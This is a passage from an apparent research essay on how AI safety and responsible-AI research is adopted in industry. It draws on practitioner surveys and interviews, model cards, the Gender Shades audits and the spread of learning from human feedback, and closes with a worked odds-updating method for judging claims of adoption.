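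The second result resembles one from medicine. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) describes a study in which expert reviewers' ratings of papers linked to the Wellcome Trust, a large funder of health research, correlated at 0.45 with citations three years later. But reviewers belong to the community that cites the papers, so even a strong correlation would show only that researchers agree with one another.

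A survey of AI practitioners would be fairly cheap. Lo and colleagues spent about 120 hours preparing and analysing theirs and $424 on software and prizes. They worked out how many people to invite as follows:

invitations = (papers × ratings wanted per paper) ÷ (papers shown to each person × response rate)

To get 30 ratings for each of 200 safety papers, with 40 summaries per person and a 15% response rate, a researcher would need to invite 1,000 practitioners:

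(200 × 30) ÷ (40 × 0.15) = 1,000

Another useful question would be whether the participant's team has used the method, and when. Two differently worded summaries of each paper would show how far the ratings depend on the wording. The hard part would be recruiting enough people from the companies that build the most widely used models, since they may not be free to describe their work.

### What AI practitioners say they use

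Without such a survey, the best evidence comes from interviews about practitioners' work in general. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who develop safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts or tasks for testing how a model behaves. Developers publish these benchmarks for others to run, but the interviewees were unsure whether anyone did. One, whose team had put its benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, recalled, "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used".

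The interviewees who worked in industry also said they tested their employers' systems with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), usage records and user feedback, but not published benchmarks. Researchers who cite a benchmark or report a score on it in a paper may therefore be almost its only users. Interviews with five people recruited through social media and professional contacts can't show how common this is. Their benchmarks dealt with subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health, so teams that test for other risks, such as help with biological weapons, might work differently.

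*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) surveyed developers who build products on other companies' models, and 86% agreed that a lack of knowledge made it hard to build in safeguards against failures. The paper concludes that research isn't reaching them. That is plausible given how much research exists, but the developers may instead lack knowledge that no paper provides, such as how a particular supplier's model tends to fail.

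The largest body of evidence is in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, the August 2026 review of 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies. Only three studies reported observing and questioning practitioners as they worked, and two ran controlled experiments. The review is therefore much better evidence of what practitioners say than of what they do.

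Practitioners most often complained about their employers. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible AI work less support than developing and releasing products, which left it short of staff, time and money. More than 120 found that practitioners lacked the knowledge or training to do the work well, including some whose job it was. More than 100 found that the available tools and guidelines were too abstract to apply to a particular system. These counts of studies don't show what share of practitioners face each problem, but they suggest that a team can know about a piece of research, agree with it and still have no time to use it.

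Research papers don't appear in the review's account of how practitioners become aware of responsible AI. In the United States and Britain, many first encountered the subject through company policies and public debate. Europeans often mentioned regulation, especially the GDPR, and Australians often mentioned their government's ethics principles. On the job, people learned from mentors and colleagues. Practitioners may still read papers without mentioning them, since people explaining how they became aware of a subject have no particular reason to list what they have read since.

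Practitioners do use the products of research. Before 2022, studies found that few practitioners knew of the free toolkits for measuring fairness, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Since 2023, many have reported using these toolkits in their daily work, along with SHAP and LIME, two methods introduced in research papers for estimating how much each input contributed to a model's output.

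Much of this apparent growth comes from comparing different people at different times, and recent studies may have recruited more specialists. One study avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously, which is evidence of a change in attitudes more than in the use of tools. Nearly all the studies also predate the spread of responsible AI research on generative AI or don't focus on it, and the review calls for more work inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Several of the reviewers work at Microsoft, which created one of the toolkits, though other companies' tools show the same pattern.

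Practitioners can also use a tool badly. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then picked results that made the model look fair. Anyone measuring adoption by downloads would count them as successful adopters.

Research also reaches companies through the people they hire. Ahmed and Jia found that a one-unit increase in a firm's collaboration with university researchers was associated with 28% higher odds of publishing responsible AI principles. The odds were 19% higher when the firm's AI scientists had trained in one of the 50 computer science departments most active in responsible AI research. A scientist who learned about fairness as a student and joined a company would bring that knowledge without adding to anyone's citation count. But firms that already cared about the subject may have sought out such people,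 and publishing principles doesn't mean a firm follows them.

### Model cards

Tracing one idea from its original paper into practice can give a clearer answer than asking about research in general. Model cards are the easiest to trace because anyone can read them. Chae and colleagues found that nearly all of the most popular models on Hugging Face have one, though the safety sections are often vague.

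The review adds evidence from inside companies. Studies from 2018 to 2022 often found that teams kept no records relevant to fairness or transparency, while more recent ones describe regular documentation, including model cards. Some companies now include good documentation among employees' performance targets. Practitioners also worry that documentation is becoming a compliance exercise, which fits the vague safety sections on Hugging Face.

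Companies might still have documented their models without Mitchell and colleagues' paper. Other researchers were proposing similar documents at around the same time, including datasheets for datasets and IBM's "factsheets", and regulators and customers were starting to ask for information. Hugging Face also made cards the default on its platform. But developers widely use the paper's term, "model card", and Hugging Face cites the paper in its instructions on what a card should contain. If the paper had made no difference, we would expect developers to use various names and formats. Their use of the same name and the citation are therefore strong evidence that the paper supplied the format, but weaker evidence that it caused developers to document more.

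As a further test, an analyst could take model cards written before and after Hugging Face introduced its template and count how many have the sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. If those sections were rare until the template arrived, Hugging Face was mainly responsible for spreading them, which the paper's citation count would not show.

### The Gender Shades audit

Gender Shades is the best-documented case, because researchers measured the companies' products before and after publication. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the 2017 tests in August 2018 with the same photographs and added two companies that the original study hadn't named, Amazon and Kairos. They published an expanded account as *Actionable Auditing, Revisited* (2022). The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each program's error rates on the groups of faces where it did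 worst and best.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies reduced their error rates most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Their error rates for lighter-skinned men were already low and hardly changed.

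The dates are also consistent with Gender Shades having prompted the companies' updates. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the results privately on December 19, 2017, and the press reported them in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, and Microsoft and Face++ took about 190 days. IBM and Microsoft both named Gender Shades when they announced their updates. Little safety or ethics research is named in dated company records.

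The three companies updated their products in response to a letter, press coverage and the prospect of looking worse than their competitors. Citations played almost no part. The paper came out in February 2018 and all three companies had made their updates by the end of June, so nearly all of its 3,400 citations must have come later. An analyst who waited for company researchers to cite the paper would have missed the change as it happened.

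Another possible explanation is that face analysis was improving everywhere and the companies would have released better versions without the audit. IBM took only 66 days, so it may already have had an update under way. But general progress should have improved Amazon's and Kairos's systems too. In August 2018, their overall error rates (8.7% and 6.6%) were much closer to the named companies' rates before the audit (6.2% to 12.1%) than to those companies' rates after it. This comparison is limited because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and they may have started out far worse and improved just as quickly.

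The companies could also have tuned their programs to pass this particular test. Raji and Buolamwini hadn't given them the photographs, but the original paper contained enough information to reconstruct the set. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) checked this in October 2019 with new photographs of 80 celebrities. By then Amazon had also been publicly audited, while a third company, Clarifai, had not. The table again shows the gap between the best and worst groups in percentage points.

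| Company | Gap in recognising gender | Gap in estimating age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.5 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.1 |
| Clarifai | 19.1 | 11.2 |

Microsoft's improvement held up on the new photographs, and Clarifai's result shows that they weren't easy for every program. But Microsoft and Amazon had large gaps in estimating age, which neither audit had tested. General progress should have narrowed the age gaps too, at least somewhat, so this pattern is what we would expect if the companies fixed what the auditors had measured. Age is harder to judge from a face, which could explain part of the difference, and 80 celebrities is a small sample. Clarifai had a smaller age gap, but its estimates were poor for everyone.

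The audits very probably caused much of the improvement in recognising gender. The evidence comes largely from Buolamwini, Gebru and their collaborators, who had an interest in showing that audits work, but they published their methods and error rates. They were also open about how narrow the success was. Raji and colleagues argue that guessing gender from faces can be harmful even when the guess is right, so improving accuracy may not have been the best goal for companies.

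### Learning from human feedback

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted a safer way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. People watched pairs of short video clips of a system's behaviour and chose the clip they preferred in each pair. A second program learned to predict their choices, and the system trained to earn high scores from that program. With about 900 choices, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

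OpenAI later applied the same approach to language models. It trained InstructGPT on people's rankings of the model's answers, and in January 2022 made it the default for customers of its API. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and said it had trained the model with the same methods. By 2023, Meta was using human feedback to train the chat version of Llama 2. The approach went from a safety paper to a standard part of training in about five years.

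Citations do record this path. The InstructGPT and Llama 2 papers both cite the 2017 paper and describe training a released model with the approach it introduced, so neither citation is perfunctory. But Christiano and Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, also worked on InstructGPT, so they were applying their own idea. Llama 2 is better evidence that the method spread, because none of the original authors worked on it.

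It is less clear that anyone adopted the method for safety's sake. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Any company selling a chatbot would want that improvement, whether or not it cared about the problem that motivated Christiano and colleagues. Earlier researchers had also trained systems on human judgements, so someone else might have brought the approach to language models. The history is good evidence that companies used a result from safety research, but it doesn't show that they became more concerned about safety, or that chatbots would have developed very differently without the 2017 paper.

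The paper's citation count is probably becoming a worse guide to its use. Researchers now refer to the method simply as "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and those who cite a source can choose InstructGPT instead of it. Meng and colleagues' method for finding hidden citations would show how often this happens. An analyst could collect papers that report training a model with RLHF and calculate the share that cite the 2017 paper each year. If that share fell while use of the method held steady, the count would be missing a growing part of the paper's influence.

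### Combining the evidence

Suppose a university team publishes a method for detecting reward hacking, and someone says the method changed how a company tests its models. An analyst can check this claim in five steps.

1. **State the claim so that it could be false.** "The method influenced industry" is too vague. "Lab A began using the method to test models before release in 2026, and would not have done so without the paper" names a company, a practice and a date. It also contains two claims, one about use and one about cause, which need different evidence.
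2. **List what you would see if it were false.** Lab A's researchers might still cite the paper, because researchers cite most well-known work on their subject. If the lab had developed a similar test itself, its records might describe that test before the paper came out. If a new regulation was the real cause, companies that had never heard of the paper would have changed at the same time.
3. **Look for a dated record of adoption.** The best records name the research and describe what the company did with it. Citations, patents and repositories are useful here for finding leads.
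4. **Compare with a case the research did not reach.** This could be a similar company, or another task at the same company, as in the tests of age estimation. A measurement from before publication makes the comparison much stronger.
5. **Ask how much each piece of evidence should change your mind.** Evidence supports a claim only to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

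The last step can be done with rough numbers. Take the claim that Lab A uses the method, and suppose the analyst starts out thinking that it has a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A citation from Lab A has a 90% chance of appearing if the lab uses the method and a 60% chance if it doesn't:

0.25 × (0.90 ÷ 0.60) = 0.375

Odds of 0.375 are a probability of about 27%, so the citation has barely helped. The analyst then finds a system card that says Lab A tested its model with the method. Such a statement might have a 30% chance of appearing if the lab uses the method and a 1% chance if it doesn't, for example because somebody made a mistake:

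0.375 × (0.30 ÷ 0.01) = 11.25

The probability is now about 92%. If the analyst searches and finds no such statement, they multiply the odds by 0.70 ÷ 0.99 instead, and the probability falls only from 27% to 21%. Companies leave so much of their work unpublished that a missing record is weak evidence against use.

These percentages are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. A press release and a news story based on it should count as one piece of evidence. But writing the guesses down makes the analyst estimate how likely a citation would be if the company had never used the method. For a famous paper, that chance may be close to 100%, in which case another citation is almost no evidence that the company used the method.
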